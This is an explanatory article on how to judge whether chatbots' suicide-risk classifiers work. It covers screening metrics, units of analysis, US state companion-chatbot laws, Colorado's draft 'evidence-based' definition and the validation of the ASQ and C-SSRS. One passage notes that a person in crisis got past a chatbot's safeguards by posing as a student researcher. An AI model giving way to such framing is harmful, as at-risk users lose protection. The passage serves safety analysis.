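# What counts as evidence that a chatbot's user-risk classifier works

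## What a user-risk classifier does and what it could mean for it to work

A user-risk classifier is a model that reads a chatbot's conversations and scores whether the user may be at risk, most often of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot's operator, the company that offers it, runs the classifier alongside the large language model (LLM) that writes the replies. When the score is high enough, a helpline number appears, the chatbot's replies change, or, in some services, a human reviewer opens the conversation.

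OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used the company's data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with the chatbot. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that nearly a dozen US states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from passive wishes to be dead to active planning), and that several call for "evidence-based methods" of doing so. Evidence that a classifier works has to support a specific claim about it, and "it works" can mean at least four different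 things.

### From text to action

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "In my novel, Mara is tired of everything and has decided to end her life. How does she say goodbye to her sister?" The classifier takes the text, alone or with the earlier messages, and outputs a number. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classifier that developers can build into their products, shows a common form of output. The classifier returns a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs to the category.

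The classifier flags content that scores above a threshold. In the documentation's worked example, it flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Self-harm has several categories, including one for content that promotes or depicts self-harm and another for content in which the speaker expresses an intention to do it. Mara's message might score 0.8 on depiction and 0.2 on intent (invented numbers), so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag it for depiction but not for intent. Content can go unflagged because its score is too low or because the threshold is too high. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admitted that content had slipped past ChatGPT's blocking system, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and announced that the company was tuning the thresholds.

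A flag has no effect unless the operator attaches an action to it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and operators have chosen quite different actions. On Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic, a flag brings up a banner that points the user to helplines, according to Anthropic's post on its safeguards. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the health company Sword Health in which a confirmed flag adds a safety protocol to the chatbot's instructions, which changes the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process with more steps. An automated system flags the conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify a person the user has nominated, and a small team reviews the case before any message goes out.

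Some of these systems contain more than one classifier. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, uses a fast model to flag anything possibly relevant and then a slower LLM to discard false alarms. An operator could truthfully report how few cases the fast model misses and how few false alarms get past the slower one, but neither figure would include the real cases that the slower model wrongly discards. The user is affected by whether the banner appears, which depends on both models.

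### Four measures from one table

Testing a classifier requires a reference standard, which is the judgement or event used to decide which cases are true ones, such as a clinician's reading of the transcript or the person's own answers in an interview. Suppose clinicians read 100 conversations and judge the user to be at risk in 20 of them, and the classifier flags 30 of the same conversations.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
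|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **No flag** | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four measures follow, by the formulas that Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, sets out for medical screening tests:

- Sensitivity, which machine learning calls recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 18 / (18 + 2) = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 68 / (68 + 12) = 85%.
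- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are true cases: 18 / (18 + 12) = 60%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged conversations that are non-cases: 68 / (68 + 2) = 97%.

Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, the 18 correctly flagged conversations, and people often confuse the two. Trevethan compares the mistake to reasoning that because a dog is likely to have four legs, an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog. A test can also achieve high sensitivity by coming out positive for almost everybody. He cites a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%. He therefore wants researchers to report all four measures, along with the reference standard and the sample behind them. The sample matters because, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out, the predictive values change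 with the base rate, the share of cases that are true ones. A base rate of 20 in 100 is far higher than a general-purpose chatbot would ever have, and at a lower rate the PPV would fall below 60%.

Machine-learning papers often summarize the table with a single figure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.72 here). F1 doesn't count the 68 conversations that the classifier correctly did not flag. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 performance measures on whether the correct probabilities get the best expected result, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly weighs the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both requirements.

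Two other common measures assess the scores without a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the conversations that score 0.3 are true cases.

Neither ranking nor calibration determines how a classifier performs at its threshold. Dividing every score by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues do in a thought experiment with a cancer model, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but no conversation reaches a threshold of 0.5 any more, so sensitivity drops to zero. A classifier that gave a score of 0.2 to each of the 100 conversations in the earlier example would match the observed frequency exactly, but it would flag nobody at that threshold.

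### Messages, conversations and users

The table counted conversations. Counting messages, or users over a week, would have given different numbers. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes the single message, the conversation, the series of sessions and the account as possible units of analysis.

The chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of harmless messages a unit covers. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 99.9% per message and its errors are independent of one another. For a user who sends 200 harmless messages in a week, the chance of not being flagged is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so nearly one such user in five would get a banner.

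Miss rates, by contrast, tend to be lower per conversation than per message, since a classifier can miss several messages and still catch the conversation. Areias and colleagues measured the same detector at both levels, on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. Its sensitivity was 0.92 per conversation and 0.57 per message, while its specificity was 0.85 per conversation and 0.96 per message. Much of the gap in sensitivity came from timing. In 55% of the risky conversations the detector first flagged the same message where the psychologists first saw risk, but in 21% it was two or more messages late, and each message in between counts as a miss. A two-message delay may matter little if the flag triggers a banner that stays on the screen, but it matters a lot if the chatbot answers a dangerous request in the meantime.

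An operator can thus make a classifier look better or worse without changing it, by choosing the unit. Even simple counts are hard to convert from one unit to another. OpenAI reported the 0.15% of weekly users alongside a figure of 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful.

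Some signs of risk appear only when messages are read together. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. For example, the message about Mara reads differently if the same person wrote last Tuesday that they could see no reason to go on. A classifier that scores messages one at a time cannot detect this difference, whatever threshold it uses. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry such context forward for a limited time.

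### Four things "it works" can mean

*The classifier finds text about suicide.* This is the most modest claim and the easiest to test, because a rater needs only the text. Mara's message is about suicide, so the flag is correct. Anthropic wants this flag. In its published protocol, it lists fiction with significant themes of suicide and users who ask how to help somebody else among the things its detection should pick up.

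Saying that the classifier works could mean that *it finds users who are suicidal*. Whether a flag is correct then depends on the user's actual state, which the text may not reveal. If the user is a novelist who isn't suicidal, the flag is a false positive. But people who are suicidal can also present their requests as fiction or research. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards during active suicidal ideation by posing as a student doing research. Two people can send the same message about Mara when only one of them is in danger, and no classifier that reads only the message can be right about both.

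A suicidal user may also write something that isn't clearly about suicide. Hanson reports a test in which a chatbot received a vague remark about wondering about death lately, treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Ignoring that remark could be correct for a classifier that detects text about suicide, but not for one that detects suicidal users. Testing whether a classifier detects suicidal users requires some knowledge of the person from outside the conversation, such as an interview or a screening instrument (a fixed set of questions used to find out whether someone may be at risk). Labels from clinicians who read transcripts don't fit neatly into either category, because the clinicians judge the person but have only the text. The simulated conversations of Areias and colleagues involved no real person whose risk could be judged correctly or incorrectly.

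*It predicts later harm.* Most suicidal people do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. By that estimate, a classifier that identified the high-risk group perfectly would have a PPV of 3 or 4% for death by suicide. The best predictors are earlier suicide attempts and self-injury, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* calls the predictive power of any assessment low, and Hanson knows of no universally validated method for predicting intent outside clinical settings. An operator that advertised prediction would be claiming more than clinicians can do in person.

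*Using it makes users better off.* The novelist may ignore the banner, or may think of a friend who could use the number. The suicidal writer may call, or may avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. Saltz and Leibowicz heard this fear from people with experience of such crises. They add that cutting off the conversation and displaying a crisis number is not necessarily adequate support by clinical standards. Trusted Contact can notify someone only if the user set it up beforehand. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR of "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Partnership on AI lists evaluating "outcomes that actually matter" as one of the field's open challenges.

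A banner that prevents harm can make the classifier's predictions look less accurate. If the banner leads someone to call a helpline and the crisis passes, a study of predicted harm counts the flag as a false positive because the harm never happened. Researchers could distinguish prevented harm from false alarms only by comparing people who got the banner with similar people who didn't.

### The classifier and the reply

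The suicide-safety scores that operators publish usually measure the chatbot's replies, not the classifier. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, in 86% of longer test scenarios, and 91% of the time when it had to continue a real conversation that had already gone wrong. Anthropic gave no figures for the classifier that triggers the banner. OpenAI's 91% compliance score for GPT-5 on difficult suicide and self-harm conversations also measures replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of a safety test called VERA-MH, used 90 simulated conversations to test how general-purpose chatbots handle a user at risk. Despite the word "detection" in its title, it did not examine a separate classifier.

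Detection and response can fail independently. Areias and colleagues ran each simulated conversation until their system confirmed a risk, then continued it once with the safety protocol and once without, so detection was identical in both versions. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, the estimated probability that psychologists would rate the response as proper escalation was 28% without the protocol and 88% with it. They did not examine how false alarms affected safe conversations.

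Ash separates the classifier from the chatbot. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies, and the banner depends on the classifier alone. When Stamatis and colleagues ran published safety tests on Ash, they used the conversational model without the classifier. For the live service, they counted end-to-end failures, which are true cases in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot gave the user crisis resources. This count is useful for checking whether users get a helpline number, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier works, because a case the classifier misses isn't counted as a failure if the chatbot offers the number.

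The distinction has already come up in court. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a score above 50%, while the chatbot kept talking with him (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both counts could be accurate, because the plaintiffs counted flagged messages while OpenAI counted the chatbot's replies.

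## What the laws ask for and how regulators have begun to define "evidence-based"

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal ideation or thoughts of self-harm (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. How good the detection has to be depends on each statute's wording. Several legislatures wrote "evidence-based methods", while Washington's wrote "reasonable methods". Colorado's Department of Law has proposed a definition of "evidence-based methods", the stricter phrase.

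### The wording of the statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to maintain a protocol for referring users who express suicidal ideation to a hotline or crisis text line, but it sets no standard of evidence for that duty. The term "evidence-based" appears only in the next section, among the rules for annual reports: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." A lawyer could argue from this placement that the sentence covers only the measuring an operator does for its report. Another could answer that it must also cover detection, because an operator can't report on referrals without first detecting the ideation. The statute defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation".

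The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) leaves less room for that argument. It bars an operator from offering a companion chatbot in the state unless the operator's protocol uses "evidence-based methods for detecting input" in which the user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or an intention to act on them. The bill applies a different standard, "clinical best practices and expertise", to the additional help for a user who keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), as engrossed in the House, requires only "reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm", and includes eating disorders. That wording does not require an operator to test its method, although a court might well think an untested one unreasonable.

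The wording of these laws affects how a classifier should be tested. Oregon and Washington regulate the detection of something in the text ("input", "expressions"), so clinicians reading transcripts could judge whether a classifier finds it. California requires operators to measure suicidal ideation, which is a state of the person. It can be present in a user who writes only about homework and absent in one whose messages seem to suggest it, such as the novelist who asks how Mara says goodbye to her sister.

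Lawyers' summaries of the other states' laws disagree. Tobey and colleagues quote Hawaii's law, which refers to "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. They say that, of the twelve states, only Hawaii and Oregon have laws that refer to clinical practice even indirectly. That count is too low, because California's sentence on measuring suicidal ideation has the same wording as Hawaii's. The law firm ZwillGen lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon as requiring evidence-based methods. Colorado belongs on that list, because its draft rules define the term as used in its chatbot law. For Connecticut, Hanson quotes a different standard, "clinical best practices and expertise", for how operators must respond to a user at risk. Both accounts of Connecticut could be right, since Oregon's law uses the first standard for detection and the second for follow-up.

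| State and bill | Standard | Who can act on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | "Evidence-based methods for measuring" | Injured persons, by private suit |
| Oregon SB 1546 | "Evidence-based methods for detecting" | Injured individuals, by private suit |
| Washington HB 2225 | "Reasonable methods for identifying" | Attorney general and private plaintiffs, under the Consumer Protection Act |
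| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Evidence-based methods, with a proposed definition | Attorney general |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring | Attorney general, going by Hanson's general account |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Evidence-based methods, by ZwillGen's list; "clinical best practices and expertise" for the response | Attorney general, going by Hanson's general account |

The laws also cover different products. Most apply to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over several interactions. Oregon's definition is especially narrow. It covers only systems that retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Colorado and Connecticut are among five states whose laws extend to any bot that simulates human conversation. A classifier tested on a companion app for lonely adults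 might therefore have to meet a similarly worded requirement in a general-purpose assistant, where far fewer conversations are about feelings.

### Who decides whether a method is good enough

Hanson writes that state attorneys general generally enforce the laws, and names California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington among the states that also let individuals sue. In California and Oregon, a private suit is the only remedy the chatbot law itself provides. Anyone injured by a violation there can seek an injunction and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive the annual reports and post data from them, but the statute does not give it the job of approving or rejecting a method.

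A judge or jury in California or Oregon may thus be the first to decide what "evidence-based" means, in a case about somebody who has already come to harm. The classifier's failure to flag that person would not by itself prove a violation, since even a well-tested classifier misses some people at risk. The plaintiff would have to show that the method lacked adequate evidence and that this caused the injury. The operator could cite any validation study it had, and without a definition, experts for each side could dispute whether a study on simulated users, or on messages from a different service, counts.

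### Colorado's draft definition

Governor Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act (HB 26-1263) on May 29, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires operators to report to the attorney general every year. The report must include any further metrics he considers necessary to judge the "efficacy and reliability" of their safeguards and protocols. The Act doesn't require him to write rules, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says he thought rules would clarify the obligations, including what the report must contain.

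The Colorado Department of Law filed its proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* on August 11, 2026. The draft defines an "Evidence-Based Method" for measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm as one validated by empirical research and "scientifically tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity, and specificity." It gives four examples: the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), and frameworks such as SAFE-T. Other methods can also qualify.

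A method is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance when two raters apply it to the same person, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. These are sensible things to test, but the definition sets no minimum for any of them. If an operator's study found a sensitivity of 40%, the method would still have been scientifically tested for sensitivity. The definition also doesn't specify the reference standard, the people or texts in the study, or the unit of analysis. The Sword Health detector was far more sensitive per conversation than per message, and under this wording its operator could cite either figure.

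The same draft is stricter about age estimation than about suicide detection. Operators must test their age-estimation methods and show with figures that their accuracy is "in line with industry standard rates", and the draft refers them to an international standard for age assurance. They must also report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and vice versa. The draft has no equivalent requirements for suicide detection. One likely reason is that age estimation already has standards and customary error rates, while suicide detection in chatbots has neither.

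The draft uses the defined term in two other places. Colorado's law requires extra steps for users with "repeated or severe crisis indicators", and the draft counts an indicator as severe when an evidence-based method shows a heightened level of risk. The draft also requires operators to use an evidence-based method as the reference standard in their annual report, to work out what share of their crisis referrals answered messages that "actually involved suicidal ideation or self-harm risk." If an operator's own classifier qualifies as an evidence-based method, the operator could use it both to issue referrals and to confirm them, and every referral would count as correct. To close this loophole, the draft would need to require a separate method for the check.

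This text may have changed. In an informal comment round that closed on July 13, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked the Colorado Department of Law to clarify key terms and exemptions, and the industry group NetChoice (2026) asked for flexible compliance standards and objective safety criteria. After the August filing, the department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on any part of the rules. Its specific questions all concerned a separate law on automated decisions that the same rules implement, not the definition of an evidence-based method.

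The department issued an interim draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce acknowledged "a number of constructive revisions" but asked that obligations begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the October 26 hearing complained of conflicts with existing laws and a tight timetable. A lawyer for the privacy organization EPIC testified there for stronger rules. By early December, less than a month before the Act takes effect, there was no report of a final rule. The August definition remains a proposal, and it may not have survived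 the October revision or may not survive the final one.

### Questions put to a person and inferences from text

Every example in the definition comes from clinical practice. The C-SSRS is a structured set of questions about suicidal thoughts, intent, plans and behavior. Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks how often over the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The ASQ is a short series of yes-or-no questions that hospital staff ask patients. With SAFE-T, a clinician reviews risk and protective factors, asks directly about suicide, and then judges how high the risk is. These tools all involve asking the person questions about suicide or self-harm, whereas a chatbot's classifier estimates risk from the person's messages.

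A patient who answers "no" to a screening question about wanting to be dead may be lying, but has still answered the question. A chatbot user who writes about a tax return for twenty minutes hasn't denied wanting to be dead, yet the classifier gives the conversation a low score that looks the same as the score of someone who is well. Item 9 also covers a fixed period of two weeks, whereas a chatbot user may be describing something that happened ten years ago.

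An operator could try to connect these questionnaires to its classifier in several ways. The chatbot could ask a user the ASQ questions after the classifier flags them. This is roughly how the ASQ was meant to be used, though in a new setting, but the published studies of the ASQ would provide no evidence about the classifier that chose whom to ask. A user whom the classifier missed would never see the questions. Clinicians could instead read transcripts and sort them by the C-SSRS categories, which would supply labels for a test. Those labels would record what a reader could infer, and the person might have answered differently. Or the operator could instruct an LLM to estimate how the user would have answered the questionnaire. This third approach uses the questionnaire's name and vocabulary, but the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity were measured by asking people, so the operator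 would have to measure them again for the LLM's estimates.

SAFE-T is a poor fit even for the definition that names it. Sensitivity and specificity require a result that is either positive or negative, but SAFE-T has no cut-off score because the clinician decides the level of risk. Researchers could test how well clinicians assess risk with it, but the findings would depend on the clinicians' judgment as much as on the framework.

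Colorado's draft still leaves room for classifiers because its list is open, and it is clearly written with them in mind. An operator's report could describe automated classification, keyword matching, the thresholds for human review, and how the operator distinguishes real risk from figurative or hypothetical language. But the four examples set no precedent for classifiers, the case that matters most. A company with a classifier can learn from the definition that it needs a validation study, but very little about what would make the study good.

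### What a count of referrals shows

From July 1, 2027, California's operators must report their protocols and how many times they issued a crisis referral in the preceding calendar year. Oregon and Washington require operators to publish a similar count on their websites. Hanson says this reporting can promote accountability and help policymakers judge whether the safety measures are effective. A count of referrals can't help them judge effectiveness. For example, three hypothetical operators could each handle a million conversations in a year and issue 2,000 referrals.

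| | Referrals | Correct referrals | True cases | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 2,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 45% | 90% |
| Operator B | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 10% |
| Operator C | 2,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 45% | 9% |

All three would report the same number to California. Operator B's classifier is nearly useless, and operator C's, whose users are at risk ten times as often, misses nine cases in ten. An operator could raise its count by lowering the threshold or by showing the hotline number to everyone who logs in. A rise from one year to the next might come from a better classifier, a worse one, more users or more distress among them.

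California's statute even makes it hard for operators to volunteer better evidence. The report "shall include only the information listed", which is the count of referrals and the protocols, so an operator that knew its classifier's sensitivity could include the figure only by treating it as part of a protocol. Hanson worries that operators will struggle to produce accurate reports because LLMs miss passive ideation. Operators could still accurately count the referrals they issued, but it would be a mistake to read that count as the number of users at risk.

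The Colorado Department of Law's August draft goes a good deal further. Operators would report the total number of conversations as a denominator, and the share of referrals that were correct, which is in effect the PPV. Those two figures expose operator B. They don't separate A from C, because PPV contains no information about the cases a classifier missed. For missed cases the draft asks for a description: how the operator identifies and measures failures to detect, whether its protocols keep performing after changes to the service, and which efficacy and reliability metrics it uses, with their values over time. The operator picks the metrics. The department could, however, demand the underlying records or a demonstration, and the operator would have thirty days to comply. (The first report is due on July 1, 2027 and is supposed to cover calendar year 2027, which will be half over, so that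 clause at least needs correcting.)

### Two other legal standards of evidence

"Evidence-based" has a much more exact meaning in American education law. The Every Student Succeeds Act, a 2015 federal law, sorts programs into tiers by the design of the studies behind them. Strong evidence requires at least one well-designed and well-implemented experiment. Moderate evidence requires at least one quasi-experiment, which compares groups that researchers did not assign at random. Promising evidence requires at least one correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias. For all three tiers, the study must find a statistically significant effect on student outcomes or other relevant outcomes. A fourth tier covers programs whose rationale is based on good research, if someone continues to study their effects. Only the top three tiers count for certain school-improvement grants.

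These tiers grade evidence that using something helps, while Colorado's definition grades evidence that a measurement is accurate. A classifier could meet either standard and fail the other. It might accurately identify suicidal users but trigger a banner they all ignore, while a less accurate one might trigger a reply that helps some people. A standard like the one for schools would push operators to show that the classifier makes users better off, which is the hardest claim to test and presumably the one legislators care about. The fourth tier also lets schools use something new before experiments have tested it, but requires continuing efforts to gather evidence.

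The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors that include the kind of claim and the harm if it is false. In 2025 the FTC applied this standard to a text classifier, Workado's detector of AI-written text, which the company had advertised as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, not much better than a coin toss. The model was trained on academic writing, but Workado sold the detector for text of every kind. The FTC's order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires the company to keep that evidence.

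In the Workado case, the required evidence depended on the claim, a point that Colorado's draft leaves open. A company that claims 98% accuracy on ordinary text needs a test on ordinary text, not just a good result on student essays. By the same logic, an operator that advertised its ability to find suicidal teenagers would need evidence about teenagers. The weakness of this approach is that an operator that publishes no accuracy figure has little to substantiate, whereas the state laws apply even to operators that make no claims. The FTC's approach and the state laws could both apply to the web pages where operators must describe their protocols. An operator that calls its method "evidence-based" there has made a factual statement to consumers, and the FTC might ask for the evidence behind it.

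### Ambiguity, privacy and the case for the mandate

Hanson calls the aim of protecting vulnerable users "undeniably vital" but objects to the means. Compliance staff don't know which methods regulators will accept. Automated systems may treat frustration or a hypothetical remark as a crisis, and intrude on users who don't need help. Another method, ecological momentary assessment, has people answer brief surveys on their phones during the day. It depends on their willingness to keep answering, which varies with the study and the population. Hanson finds little consensus on which signals predict risk best.

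Her privacy objection is harder to answer. Detecting risk means inferring something about a user's mental health, and Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data privacy law heavily restrict the processing of inferred health data. Oregon makes this harder by requiring detection of "intent", which users often don't state. Building and testing the classifier requires more data. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify clinical records. One is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, which can also remove context that a model needs to interpret the text. The other is for an expert to judge that the risk of identification is small. This can preserve more of the context, but a capable LLM may then identify people from details of what they wrote.

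Under rules like those in Vermont's H 814, people can refuse or later withdraw permission to use their sensitive data. Hanson points out that those who do may be the users whose conversations matter most for identifying risk. Losing their data would affect the validation study as well as the training data. If users who fear a police visit opt out more often than others, the study would measure the classifier's sensitivity only for the users who stayed in.

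The conflict is sharper for sensitivity than for PPV. To estimate PPV, reviewers need to read only the conversations that the classifier flagged. To estimate sensitivity, they must also look for true cases among the conversations it did not flag, nearly all of which belong to people who have shown no sign of risk and never expected anyone to read them. California and Colorado keep personal information out of the reports, which protects users from public exposure, but reviewers would still have to read these conversations to produce a sound estimate of sensitivity. A legislature that wants evidence about missed cases would have to provide a lawful way to collect it.

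Supporters of the mandates point to the harm chatbots may do, particularly to minors. In its findings, the Washington Legislature called companion chatbots "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy" and warned that they may reinforce thoughts of self-harm or suicide, particularly in minors. State Representative Sean Camacho, who sponsored Colorado's bill, said constituents had told him of children who harmed themselves after chatbots had "sexually groomed" them, according to KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). He said only the state's tax-limitation law had come up more often between sessions. If legislatures waited for a universally validated method, operators could use an untested one, or none, in the meantime. The complaint about ambiguity is at least as good a reason to clarify the definition as to drop the requirement.

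Some parents think Colorado's law requires too little. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that members of the group Blue Rising want legislators to strengthen it in 2027, and that parents criticized phrases such as "reasonable measures" during its passage. California has added another law, for companion chatbots available to children, that requires documented risk assessments, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. A precise standard of evidence would address the parents' complaint about loose wording and much of the industry's complaint about uncertainty. It would also require operators to read more of their users' conversations, which health data laws discourage.

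## How clinical suicide-screening questionnaires are validated

Colorado's draft rules name the C-SSRS, the ASQ and item 9 of the PHQ-9 as evidence-based methods. Researchers have tested all three on thousands of people, and clinicians routinely call them "validated". That word covers several kinds of study, most of which did not test whether the questionnaire identifies people who will die by suicide.

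### How researchers built the ASQ

In *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012) set out to develop a questionnaire that emergency staff without psychiatric training could use with young patients. "Suicide risk" can mean having suicidal thoughts today, having attempted suicide in the past, or being likely to attempt it next month, and a question that detects one of these may be poor at detecting another. The researchers chose to detect clinically significant suicidal ideation, as measured by a longer existing questionnaire, the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire (SIQ).

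The researchers then drew up 17 candidate questions from published research, interviews with experts and older questionnaires, and tested them on a small group. Research assistants asked 524 patients aged 10 to 21 all 17 questions in three children's emergency departments, with the parents out of the room, and then immediately gave each patient the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire (SIQ). Of these patients, 98 were at elevated risk according to the SIQ.

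Some questions that seemed sensible did badly. Asking about hopelessness, for example, did little to pick out the 98, because more than half of the patients said they had felt hopeless at some time. The question that agreed best with the SIQ was whether the patient had wished to be dead in the past few weeks. The final ASQ consists of that question and three others: whether patients had felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, whether they had thought about killing themselves in the past week, and whether they had ever tried to. A "yes" to any of the four makes the result positive.

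Adding questions to a screening questionnaire has the same effect as lowering a threshold: sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The question about past attempts alone had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 94%. All four questions together had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6%. A fifth question would have identified one more patient but produced about seven more false alarms, and the researchers left it out.

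Horowitz and colleagues chose the four questions and measured their accuracy on the same patients, which tends to inflate figures like these, and they acknowledge that they had no second group to check the result on. Their reference standard was another questionnaire, the SIQ, rather than a clinician's interview. A patient who hid suicidal thoughts on the ASQ would probably have hidden them on the SIQ a few minutes later, and the study would have counted that patient as a correct negative.

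Researchers also test reliability, which matters most for the C-SSRS because an interviewer has to rate the answers. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, used it with 804 adults who had come to Swedish psychiatric emergency services after harming themselves. Agreement between raters, adjusted for chance, was at least 0.82 (where 1 is perfect) on most questions about ideation but only 0.63 on what deterred the person from acting. Reliability can also change from one group of patients to another. Internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to related questions go together, was 0.49 in this study for the questions on the intensity of ideation, but the scale's developers had found 0.94 in a group of American adolescents.

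### A questionnaire is valid for a use and a population

The letter *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* warned that drug trials were using the C-SSRS in groups in which nobody had tested it, such as young children and cognitively impaired patients. It argued that the scale's results could be trusted only to the extent that researchers showed it to be valid in those groups too.

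Researchers have validated the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) many times. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* cites a 2020 study of adult medical and surgical patients in which the ASQ had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89%. *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool* compared a translated version with a clinician's assessment of 300 patients. The translation was nearly as sensitive as the original, at 94.2%, but its specificity was 73.9%, so it wrongly flagged about twice the share of people not at risk. The translation, the patients and the reference standard had all changed, and any of them could account for the difference.

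Some populations still have no validation study. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* reports that nobody had validated the ASQ among American Indian and Alaska Native people, although a health service was using it with them. A large American study of the ASQ included 105 adolescents from these groups, but only five attempted suicide during follow-up, which is too few to estimate sensitivity.

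### Obvious cases and difficult ones

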